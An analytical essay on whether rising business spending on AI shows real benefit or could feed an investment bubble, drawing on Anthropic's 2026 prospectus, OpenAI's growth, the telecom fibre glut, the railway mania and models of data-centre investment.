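Businesses are spending far more on AI than they did a year ago, although most executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity at their firms. Some investors trust the spending more than the surveys. They argue that if AI had only fooled its customers, the customers would notice that the promised savings never came and stop paying, so those who renew and buy more must be benefiting. Azhar (2026) took this view of Anthropic's accounts in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, describing a business with "satisfied customers".

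Customers' spending is good evidence that the benefit is real, because people are usually more careful with money than with survey answers. Customers also don't need to guess how long each task would have taken without AI. A law firm, for example, can see whether it is handling more contracts with the same staff and earning more as a result.

### What a purchase proves

A purchase shows only that the buyer expected a benefit worth more than the price. A renewal is better evidence if the buyer has learned how well the product works. But most developers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down, so a renewal doesn't prove that a tool saves time.

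In a company, the buyer is often not the user. A finance director who approves 5,000 subscriptions may rely on what staff say about the time they save, and staff can be wrong. The director may also be trying to please a board that wants to see AI in use, which Acemoglu says is common. Fear of falling behind can be a more sensible motive. A bank that sees a one-in-five chance of AI transforming its business might pay for AI now so that its staff learn to use it, even if the bank earns nothing from it this year. But the bank would stop paying if it came to see that chance as remote.

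Trial budgets can make demand look larger than it will be. Suppose a firm spends $1 million trying ten AI tools, then keeps the best one for $300,000 a year. The trial was a success, but the firm's spending on AI falls by 70 percent.

Low prices can have a similar effect. If a service costs $30 to provide and sells for $20, customers who value it at $25 will buy it and be right to do so. But they will leave if the seller raises the price to $30, so the seller can't make money from them.

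### Anthropic's accounts

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. A week later, it added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next table uses figures from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Some entries for the first two quarters come from subtracting later quarters from its totals.

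| 2026 | Revenue | Computing cost | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. However, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Prices for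 the short-notice computing power were much higher than under the company's long contracts, while the donation charge used no cash.

Headlines have also reported much larger losses. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from changes in the recorded value of convertible notes and similar financing. Convertible notes are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the borrower has to record a loss even though it has paid out no cash. Over the same nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. The $104 billion loss therefore does not show that Anthropic sells its product below cost.

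The gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers, is a better test. It can't be calculated from the computing costs in the table, because they also include research and training new models. In June PitchBook (2026) estimated the gross margin at about 44 percent. If that is roughly right, customers on average pay well above what it costs to serve them, although some heavy users on flat monthly subscriptions may not.

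Most customers could also leave easily. About 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months came from usage-based charges. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic had earned in the previous three months. Anthropic itself had signed about $895 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for computing. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that this mismatch could reduce the company's margins if demand slows. Customers' freedom to leave is bad for investors, but it makes the revenue better evidence of benefit, since few customers are paying only because a contract forces them to.

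The revenue is also spread across many customers. More than 11,900 had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. The five largest accounted for about 25 percent of revenue over nine months and 21 percent in the third quarter.

Net revenue retention is about 900 percent, which means that customers who together paid $1 million a year ago now pay about $9 million. If the figure covers all customers, roughly three quarters of current revenue (9/12) comes from customers who have had at least a year to find out whether AI helps them. Few would increase their spending ninefold on something they had found useless.

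But an average can hide many disappointed customers. If ten customers each pay $100, nine leave and the tenth raises its spending to $9,000, net revenue retention is also 900 percent. A year is also a short time to discover some harms, such as code that is hard to maintain. Azhar notes that more than 80 percent of revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers probably switch because the new models are better, but hardly any of them have seen the long-term results of the model they are paying for.

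Some published figures are also out of date. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) put the computing commitments at $518 billion, based on a leaked draft. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter, but the amended filing later put it at 15 percent.

### OpenAI's stalled growth

OpenAI's recent results are weaker. Its revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). But at the end of November its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's target.

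Annualised revenue is a loose measure. Companies usually calculate it by taking the revenue of a recent period, such as a month, and assuming it will continue for a year. If a customer forgets to limit its employees' use of AI and runs up a $10 million bill in one month, that adds $120 million to the seller's annualised revenue, even if the customer sets a strict limit the next day. OpenAI is a private company and declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

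The reported cause of the slowdown suggests that AI customers are not easily fooled. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, and several early testers disliked it. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that one called it almost unusable for really complex work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was very smart but admitted that the company had a lot to do to make its models easier to work with. By one measure, OpenAI's share of spending on models that developers build into their own software was 5.9 percent after the launch, compared with 23.9 percent at the same stage after GPT-6.

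Customers therefore seem to notice when a model is less useful than another, however clever it is. That doesn't prove they can tell how much AI helps compared with no AI. A programmer can try two models in the same afternoon and see which makes more mistakes, but may not have worked without AI in the past year.

OpenAI also loses far more than Anthropic. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in OpenAI's latest quarter. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion. If both figures refer to the same quarter, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. Some of that money went on developing future models, so the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI charges customers less than it costs to serve them. But it does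 mean investors are paying for a large part of what OpenAI does.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare directly because the companies count sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer buys $1 of AI through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Accounting rules allow both methods, but Anthropic's revenue lead would be smaller if both companies used the same one.

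On 2 December OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users. Many of them presumably pay for their own subscriptions, so they aren't buying under pressure from a board, but they may still be wrong about how much time the subscription saves them.

### Customers who compare the cost with the benefit

Business customers have begun to complain about their bills. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a "sticker shock phase", and Altman called worries about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Yet Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent in the quarter after the Axios article, so if some companies were capping their spending, others more than made up for it.

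A company may cap spending on AI even if it finds AI useful. Suppose an engineer's first $200 of AI use each month saves $1,000 of work, and the next $200 saves $50. The engineer may spend all $400 because the employer pays. A $200 cap would leave the employer $150 a month better off and keep nearly all of the benefit, but it would halve the AI company's revenue from that engineer. Some of AI companies' current revenue may come from this kind of low-value use, even at firms where AI is well worth having.

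Customers can also save money by choosing a cheaper model. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5. A company that moves simple jobs from Fable to Sonnet pays 80 percent less for output on those jobs if the number of tokens stays the same.

Others switch to Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download, adapt and run. Sacra reports that Cursor, the maker of the code editor in METR's first trial, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. American companies also rent out a newer Kimi model on computers in the United States. A software company that switches has more control over its costs and can keep its customers while paying Anthropic less.

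Such a move is bad for the seller but fairly good evidence that the work is useful. Suppose a company pays $40 for AI to review a batch of contracts. The review is worth $100 to the company and costs the seller $20. A rival then offers an equally good review for $15.

| | Expensive model | Cheaper rival |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the customer | $100 | $100 |
| Price | $40 | $15 |
| Customer's gain | $60 | $85 |
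| First seller's profit | $20 | $0 |

If the reviews were worthless, the company would do better to stop buying them than to look for a cheaper supplier. Switching suppliers shows that it still wants the reviews. The first seller could try to keep the customer by matching the price, but would then lose $5 on every batch.

The customer could still be wrong about the value. Paying $15 shows only that they expect at least $15 of benefit, and they may have left the expensive model because they stopped believing the reviews were worth $40. But competition already seems to be lowering prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Heavier use more than made up for this, and total revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

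Some customers switch AI providers for reasons other than price or quality. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Sacra.

### When a supplier finances its customer

Critics also suspect that AI companies and their suppliers are passing the same money back and forth, which they call circular financing. In one such deal, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, according to the investment firm inter.capital. The money moves as follows:

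1. Amazon pays Anthropic for a stake in the company. Amazon doesn't record this as an expense, because it has exchanged cash for an asset.
2. Anthropic uses the money to rent computers from AWS.
3. AWS records the rent as revenue, so Amazon's sales rise.
4. If investors see the growth and value Anthropic more highly, Amazon's stake also gains value.

Suppliers have long helped customers pay. A tractor maker may lend a farmer the price of a tractor, which the farmer repays by selling wheat. This is ordinary vendor credit, and the tractor sale reflects real demand because people outside the deal buy the wheat. If nobody wants the wheat, the tractor maker has recorded a sale but will never get its money back. Buying shares in a customer is riskier than lending to it, since the customer doesn't have to repay anything.

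So it matters whether the AI company could pay its supplier from sales to others. Amazon's $25 billion would cover at most a quarter of the $100 billion that Anthropic has promised to AWS. Anthropic must find the rest elsewhere, and so far it seems able to. In the first nine months of 2026 it had revenue of $33.2 billion, and its operations generated cash even after it paid for computing. Anthropic didn't need Amazon's investment to make those payments, but it may in future, because its commitments are much larger than its current revenue.

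OpenAI depended much more on investors in 2025. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI's revenue was too small to cover even those payments, so anyone who treated all of Microsoft's income from OpenAI as a sign of what customers would pay for AI would have overestimated demand. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, but OpenAI had other investors too, so Microsoft's own money could have covered only part of the shortfall.

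Google is also both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion with it. Anthropic's commitments to Google and AWS total at least $221 billion, about a quarter of all the spending it has promised. These deals could therefore meaningfully exaggerate the demand for cloud computing. They exaggerate the demand for Claude less, because even if Anthropic's five largest customers were all investors or suppliers, about three quarters of its revenue would still come from other customers.

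### Data that would separate lasting demand from mistaken demand

Customers who are wrong about AI will stop paying only if they find out. Suppose 100 firms buy an AI system, and 40 of them gain from it and always renew. The other 60 gain nothing, and each year a fraction d of those still paying discover this and leave. After n years, the number still paying is

40 + 60(1 − d)ⁿ

The next table compares firms that learn quickly, with d = 0.5, and firms that learn slowly, with d = 0.1.

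| Years since purchase | Fast learners still paying | Share of them that gain nothing | Slow learners still paying | Share of them that gain nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 43% | 94 | 57% |
| 2 | 55 | 27% | 89 | 55% |
| 3 | 48 | 16% | 84 | 52% |

A seller would much rather report the slow learners' renewal rates, but after three years more than half of those customers are still paying for a product that doesn't benefit them. A high renewal rate is therefore good evidence of a real benefit only when customers have a good way to tell whether they benefit.

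AI companies could help by publishing renewal figures separately for the customers who started in each quarter. They should report how many customers leave as well as how much the rest spend in total, because a few fast-growing accounts can hide many departures. If many customers leave early but the rest stay for years, the early losses were probably trials and mistaken purchases. If customers keep leaving at the same rate, demand is less secure than total revenue suggests.

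It would also help to know what customers do when free credits, introductory discounts or underpriced subscriptions end. A customer who keeps using AI at a price that covers the seller's full costs is worth far more to investors than one who leaves when the discount ends.

Spending by firms that measure their results would be the best evidence. If some firms ran an experiment like the one described earlier for a construction company, and then spent as much on AI as similar firms that had not measured their results, critics would have a hard time attributing that spending to an illusion. But firms that measure carefully may also be better at using AI, so their spending could make the benefit to other firms look too large. If even these firms cut back after seeing their results, other customers' spending would look much more like a mistake.

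## How overestimated benefits can inflate an investment bubble

If AI isn't helping customers but they are slow to discover this, they keep paying for it, which makes the seller look more valuable than it is. The seller's share price can be more inflated than the customers' estimates of AI's benefits, because the price depends on expected growth over many years.

### Why growth forecasts matter so much

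If a company's payouts grow at a constant yearly rate g forever, and investors require a yearly return r that is higher than g, the earlier formula for fundamental value simplifies to

P = D/(r − g)

where D is next year's payout and P is the price. Suppose a company will pay out $10 billion next year and investors require a return of 10 percent. With growth of 5 percent, the company is worth $200 billion. If investors expect 7 percent instead, they will pay $333 billion, or 67 percent more.

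The same two-point error does more damage when the company really is growing fast.

| True growth | Value | Price if investors expect 2 points more | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 billion | $125 billion | 25% |
| 5% | $200 billion | $333 billion | 67% |
| 7% | $333 billion | $1,000 billion | 200% |

Errors about next year's payout matter less. Investors who overestimate it by 10 percent but are right about growth overpay by only 10 percent. How long they expect fast growth to last also matters. If they expect 7 percent for ten years and 5 percent after that, they pay about $232 billion, which is 16 percent too much. Most of the 67 percent overpayment comes from assuming that the faster growth will never end.

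### From a user's estimate to a share price

Suppose an insurer gives AI to 1,000 claims handlers. They say it saves each of them five hours a week, but it really saves two. Their manager may pass on the five-hour figure without checking it, especially if the board wants to hear that staff are using AI. Technology writer Jeffrey Funk's Mind Matters article *AI and the extraordinary claims made without extraordinary evidence* reports that employees at some companies have used as much AI as they could just to look enthusiastic, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". The manager could catch the error by counting how many claims the team settles.

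Executives see less of the work itself. Funk cites a Wall Street Journal report in which two thirds of staff below management level said AI saved them less than two hours a week or no time at all, while more than 40 percent of executives said it saved them more than eight hours. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, since executives may do more of the writing and summarising that AI does well. But an executive who saves a day a week may assume that the claims handlers do too. The exaggeration then starts with the executive, and staff who report modest savings could correct it if asked. Company results are another check, which may be why most executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity.

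The insurer might then announce that AI saves it 250,000 hours a year, when the true figure is 100,000. Companies prefer to announce successes, and auditors check their accounts but don't normally check claims about hours saved. If the accounts show that costs haven't fallen and sales haven't risen, an analyst can see that the saved hours haven't yet raised profits.

Analysts who forecast the AI seller's profits may take many such announcements as evidence of future demand. They also see the seller's revenue, which includes the insurer's subscriptions whether or not these are worth the price, so the handlers' mistake can affect the share price even if no analyst believes the announcement. To catch the mistake, analysts would have to find out whether customers are earning more, or are renewing after measuring their results.

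Investors may focus more on the share price than on any of this. Smith recounts in Mind Matters that during the internet boom, established companies doubled their share prices on average just by adding ".com" to their names. Rising prices attract more buyers, who push prices up further.

Sceptical investors can push prices down by selling, but they lose out if they sell too early. GQG Partners, which manages $160 billion, moved its funds away from AI shares in late 2024 and early 2025, which hurt their performance, according to Morningstar's *GQG*. Brian Kersmanc, one of its portfolio managers, argues that huge orders for chips don't disprove a bubble. The chip maker records the sale immediately, while the buyer spreads the cost over three to ten years, so both can report good profits before anyone knows whether the chips will pay for themselves. Kersmanc also says that progress in AI models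 levelled off after GPT-4, but the mathematical and programming results of 2026 contradict this.

### Expecting recent growth to continue

The simplest theory of bubbles is that investors see fast growth and assume it will last. For a bubble to form this way, the growth must only look lasting, and customers who overestimate AI could produce such growth.

Suppose an AI company had 6,000 subscribers last year. This year 2,000 people join because the product helps them, and another 2,000 join because they wrongly think it will. The company now has 10,000 subscribers when it should have 8,000, an excess of 25 percent. But growth appears to be 67 percent when it should be 33 percent. An investor who projects each rate forward for three years gets very different totals:

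10,000 × 1.67³ ≈ 46,000 and 8,000 × 1.33³ ≈ 19,000

The first forecast is more than twice the second. Growth will slow once the company runs out of new customers who will end up disappointed, even if every existing subscriber stays. Investors who counted on 67 percent would then have to cut their forecasts, and the share price would probably fall well before the company's revenue did.

### When investors disagree

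A bubble can also form when investors are right on average. *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) studies markets where investors disagree and can't easily bet against a share. Investors usually do this by short selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later, hoping the price will have fallen.

Suppose two groups of investors both think a share's future dividends are worth $100. News will arrive next year, but each group trusts a different source, so one group will then value the dividends at $120 and the other at $80. Nobody knows yet which group will be more optimistic, but whoever owns the share will be able to sell it to that group for $120. Ignoring interest, investors will therefore pay $120 today, although none of them thinks the dividends are worth more than $100.

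The extra $20 is the value of being able to resell to someone more optimistic. The average opinion is $100 throughout, so the premium can exist even if nobody overestimates the technology today. If short selling were easy, pessimists could borrow shares next year and sell them, which would push the price back towards $100 and remove most of the premium. The premium is larger if investors are more overconfident about their own information, or if the company's prospects are more volatile.

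Internet shares fitted this description in some ways. In an earlier draft, Scheinkman and Xiong (2002) cite research showing that short selling them was very expensive at the margin. Internet companies accounted for as much as 20 percent of the dollar value of trading in the American stock market, but never more than 6 percent of the market's total value. Early investors and employees usually have to wait some months after a company goes public before selling their shares. Research cited in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* found that as these waiting periods ended, the supply of tradable internet shares rose sharply and prices collapsed at about the same time. Under this theory, more shares for sale would lower prices, but bad news about the companies could also have caused the fall.

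Investors have plenty to disagree about with AI, because revenue is soaring but productivity figures are weak. But they can short large listed companies such as Microsoft fairly easily. The theory fits OpenAI better because it is private, so investors who think it is overvalued have almost no way to bet against it.

### A boom and crash without irrationality

Prices can rise and fall as in a bubble even when investors are rational. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains this with a model in which nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be.

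Uncertainty about growth can make a share more valuable. If the company that will pay out $10 billion next year is equally likely to grow by 3 or 7 percent, it is worth either $143 billion or $333 billion, an average of $238 billion. If its growth were certain to be 5 percent, it would be worth only $200 billion.

While few businesses use the technology, investors can protect themselves by owning many other shares, and good news about the technology raises prices. As it spreads, the whole economy starts to depend on it, so a disappointment would hurt nearly every share at once. Investors demand a higher return for a risk they can't avoid. If the required return rises from 10 to 12 percent and expected growth is 5 percent, a company's value falls from $200 billion to $143 billion, even though nobody has lowered their forecast of its payouts.

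Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 possible histories, and the economy adopted the new technology on a large scale in only about 2 percent of them. In those histories, the average price of innovative companies, relative to the capital invested in them, rose and then fell for five years. Investors couldn't have predicted the fall, because they didn't know whether the technology would catch on. The apparent bubble is partly a selection effect, because people looking back study the technologies that caught on.

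The researchers found that the Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies, behaved much as the model predicts. Its volatility tripled between 1997 and 2002, it became twice as sensitive to movements in the wider market, and it reached its lowest point in 2002, just before American productivity growth sped up. But Scheinkman and Xiong's model also predicts high volatility, and it can explain why investors sometimes valued a parent company at less than its stake in an internet subsidiary. Rational investors would seem to have little reason to buy the subsidiary's shares when they could get the same stake for less by buying the parent.

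If Pástor and Veronesi are right, AI shares could crash just as AI was proving valuable. A crash would therefore be poor evidence that investors had been fooled. It might also be temporary. Shiller (2014) points out that the booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all started again within a few years.

### The belief that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, many people in telecommunications believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, found that it had been doubling about once a year since 1997. Traffic did grow at the faster rate in 1995 and 1996, but people kept quoting that rate for years.

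Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, showed that simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, so over the six years from the end of 1994 it would have grown by a factor of

16⁶ ≈ 17 million.

Doubling once a year would have multiplied internet traffic by only 64. At the faster rate, each internet user would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second day and night, even assuming a generous 500 million users worldwide. Most users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

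The claim spread in much the way critics think exaggerations about AI spread. According to Odlyzko (2010), executives at the internet provider UUNet had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole internet. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce attributed to UUNet an estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The department's source was a paper by the company Inktomi with data only up to 1996, as *The size and growth rate of the Internet* pointed out later in 1998. According to ClickZ, the figure then appeared in share-offering documents, investor presentations and analysts' reports.

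James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, repeated the claim to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that demand for fibre-optic cable would exceed supply. The analyst Jack Grubman wrote that shares in companies with bandwidth were "good values at any price", because nobody could predict how much demand would result from growth.

In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers whether they had believed the claim at the time, and summarised their answers in *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Newcomers, especially at small companies, had often taken the claim seriously because their own traffic was growing very fast. Experienced engineers at large companies had known by the late 1990s that it was false, but they didn't say so publicly. Some didn't want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. The claim was also useful, because managers were less likely to question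 an expansion plan if they thought the internet was growing so fast.

AT&T's internet business told customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, although researchers elsewhere in the company had published the true figure, which was about twofold. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling. Yet when Odlyzko explained this to the business's managers and engineers in late 2000, many seemed disappointed. The belief that they were falling behind had helped them get more money from head office.

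### What the telecom companies built

Telecom companies spent more than $100 billion on fibre-optic cable, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002) compares what they built in the United States with what customers needed.

| Long-distance networks, end of 1997 to end of 2001 | Growth |
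|---|---|
| Miles of fibre | about 5 times |
| Data that each fibre could carry | about 100 times |
| Total potential capacity | about 500 times |
| Actual demand | about 4 times |

Better technology made the glut much worse. Engineers found ways to send far more data down each fibre, so companies needed fewer new cables than they had planned. Companies also assumed that the whole network would grow as fast as they thought the internet was growing. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth and was doubling every year. Voice calls used 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent, while private data lines used the other 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent. Bandwidth use as a whole was therefore growing by

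0.10 × 100 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 40 = 32.5 percent

a year, even with the internet growing as fast as it really was.

In 2001 the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that less than 9 percent of the world's fibre was in use. Some analysts objected that companies had deliberately laid spare fibre to avoid digging up the streets again (Berkeley Daily Planet, 2002). Prices are therefore better evidence of a glut. One company said the cost of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*.

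In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) say the crash came when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic. Publishing the correct growth rate in 1998 had not been enough to make them realise this. According to Noam (2006), the industry ran up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide and its shares lost $4 trillion in value.

The false growth rate wasn't the only cause. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that the boom and bust make sense only in the context of changes in regulation and technology. New rivals also built alongside each other. A telecom consultant told Gerena that in Washington, D.C., each company was laying fibre next to fibre another had laid the month before. If ten companies each build enough to serve a fifth of a city, they build twice what the city needs, even if all ten have forecast its demand correctly.

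The case is good evidence that a false belief about demand can spread from companies to investors and survive a public correction. People who used the internet were right to find it useful, so the case isn't evidence that users are easily fooled. AI investors have better data than internet investors had. The figure for Anthropic's twelvefold rise in revenue comes from its accounts, whereas hardly anyone in the 1990s could measure traffic on the whole internet. But the growth of 1995 and 1996 was also real, and investors went wrong by expecting it to continue. If Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in each of the next two years, it would rise from $17 billion a quarter to about $2.4 trillion a quarter.

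### The British railway boom

In the 1840s, British investors put even more money into railways, relative to the size of the economy, than Americans later put into telecommunications. Promoters hired "traffic takers" to estimate how much business a new line would get. One visited a country town on the day of its fair, counted the sheep, and assumed there would be as many every day of the year. He then doubled or tripled the figure to allow for growth, and calculated that sheep alone would earn the railway's investors 15 percent.

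The companies also underestimated what the lines would cost and how long they would take to build. Many investors lost everything. Odlyzko told Transformer for *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that hardly any of the British lines stood unused and that they earned enough to cover their running costs. However, they didn't earn enough to repay what they had cost to build. Much of the American fibre, by contrast, lay idle for lack of traffic.

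### Right about the technology, wrong about who profits

The main objection to the critics' argument is that a bubble can form even when investors are right about a technology's usefulness, as the railways illustrate. They can correctly expect it to change the economy and still lose their money, because competition may pass most of the benefit to customers.

Suppose AI does work worth $100 billion a year to its customers and costs $40 billion a year to provide. A company with no rivals could charge $90 billion. If several companies offer equally good AI, they might be able to charge only $45 billion in total. The last row of the table assumes that the sellers pay out all their profits, that these profits grow by 5 percent a year, and that investors require a return of 10 percent a year.

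| | One seller | Several rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the work to customers | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Price customers pay | $90 billion | $45 billion |
| Customers' gain | $10 billion | $55 billion |
| Sellers' profit | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Combined value of the sellers | $1,000 billion | $100 billion |

Investors who paid $1 trillion because they expected a monopoly would lose 90 percent of their money if rivals appeared. They would have judged AI's abilities correctly, and its users would be better off than the investors had expected.

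Pástor and Veronesi argue similarly that technology in general raises productivity permanently but profits only for a while, and that the long-run benefit goes to workers and consumers. The internet boom gives this some support. Investors in seven of its large companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and Intel, together lost 60 percent over the following ten years, according to The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble would be a much more worrisome event than many people think*. But the group also included General Electric, which had many businesses outside technology, and returns measured from the top of a boom will look poor.

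A company can keep its profits despite competition if customers find it hard to leave or if its product stays better than its rivals'. Investors in AI companies therefore need to forecast how many strong rivals there will be as well as how useful AI will become, and productivity experiments can't help them predict the number of rivals.

Data on usage and prices can help show which mistake investors have made. If customers overestimated the product, usage should fall as they find out. If competition is the problem, usage should keep rising while prices and profits fall. After the telecom crash, American internet traffic kept doubling each year, from 20,000–35,000 terabytes in December 2000 to 80,000–140,000 two years later, even as the companies that carried it went bankrupt. Usage is a less reliable guide when prices are falling fast, because disappointed customers may still use more of a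 product if it costs a tenth as much.

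## What current AI share prices and data-centre spending assume

Technology companies' spending on data centres is good evidence of how much their managers expect AI to earn, because a company that builds a data centre has to wait years to get its money back, whereas shareholders can change their minds quickly.

### What the largest companies spend

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips inside them. Five companies do most of the AI building, and *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles their capital expenditure from company accounts and forecasts.

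| Capital expenditure, in billions | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 | $83 | $132 | $200 | $285 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $31 | $53 | $91 | $180 | $255 |
| Microsoft | $24 | $44 | $65 | $175 | $250 |
| Meta | $31 | $39 | $72 | $135 | $195 |
| Oracle | $5 | $7 | $21 | $65 | $105 |
| Total | $155 | $226 | $381 | $755 | $1,090 |

The totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But the totals hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, so most of the increase since then is probably for AI. The 2027 column is Wachter and Wachter's estimate, because none of the companies had published a forecast for that year. The 2026 total equals about 2.4 percent of American GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the telecom boom, although some of the money goes to other countries.

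*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, projects about $10.3 trillion of spending on American AI data centres from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. *More to the Story than Nvidia* (Roach, 2026) compares this with an average of 1.1 percent during five earlier booms, in canals, railways, electricity, highways and telecoms, and concludes that the projected spending won't happen. The comparison doesn't prove much, because a boom can be bigger than any before it. But if companies cut their data-centre plans, chip makers will lose much of the revenue their shareholders expect.

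### Working backwards from spending to beliefs

Wachter and Wachter used these figures to estimate what managers believe about AI. The same reasoning would apply to a taxi company that earns less from each extra car because its first cars already serve the busiest streets. The company buys cars until one more would earn just enough to cover its own wear and the return investors require. If it then doubles its fleet while cars cost the same, it probably expects demand to double.

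Similarly, technology companies should keep building data centres until

α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

The left side is what one more dollar of equipment earns in a year. K is the amount of equipment, z is the AI sector's productivity, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of equipment, which Wachter and Wachter put at one third. On the right, r is the 15 percent return that investors require, and δ is the 25 percent of equipment that wears out or becomes outdated each year. One more dollar of equipment must therefore earn at least 40 cents a year.

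If productivity jumps, extra equipment earns more than that, and it pays to keep buying until K has grown by the same factor as z. Let m be this factor, I the total spending from 2024 to 2027, and K₀ the equipment the companies had before the boom. Some of the spending adds equipment and the rest replaces what wears out, which gives

m = (I/K₀ + 1 − δ)/(1 + 3δ) = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.69

with amounts in billions of dollars. The $620 billion comes from assuming that in 2022 the companies spent $155 billion just to replace the quarter of their equipment that wore out. The spending therefore makes sense only if managers expect the AI sector to become about 2.7 times as productive.

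This result depends on how long the equipment lasts. The same spending would imply a factor of 2.3 if the equipment lasted six years instead of four, and 3.4 if it lasted two. The result also depends on the 2027 spending estimate, which is uncertain. If spending in 2027 only matches the 2026 forecast, the factor falls to 2.4. The required return doesn't affect the result, since it is the same before and after the jump.

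In the model, the AI sector is about 3 percent of the economy before the boom, so growing to 2.7 times that size adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then add two more possible jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a probability of one half.

| Further jumps | Assumed probability | AI sector's share of the economy | Addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
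| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Only the first row follows from the spending up to 2027. The researchers chose the even odds to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the 58 percent is a scenario and is not inferred from the companies' investments. But even 5 percent is many times Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade.

All of these numbers depend on managers being right about how much AI will raise productivity. If AI made the sector only 1.5 times as productive, the companies would need about $930 billion of equipment but would have about $1,670 billion. The factor of 2.7 would then reflect the managers' mistaken expectations.

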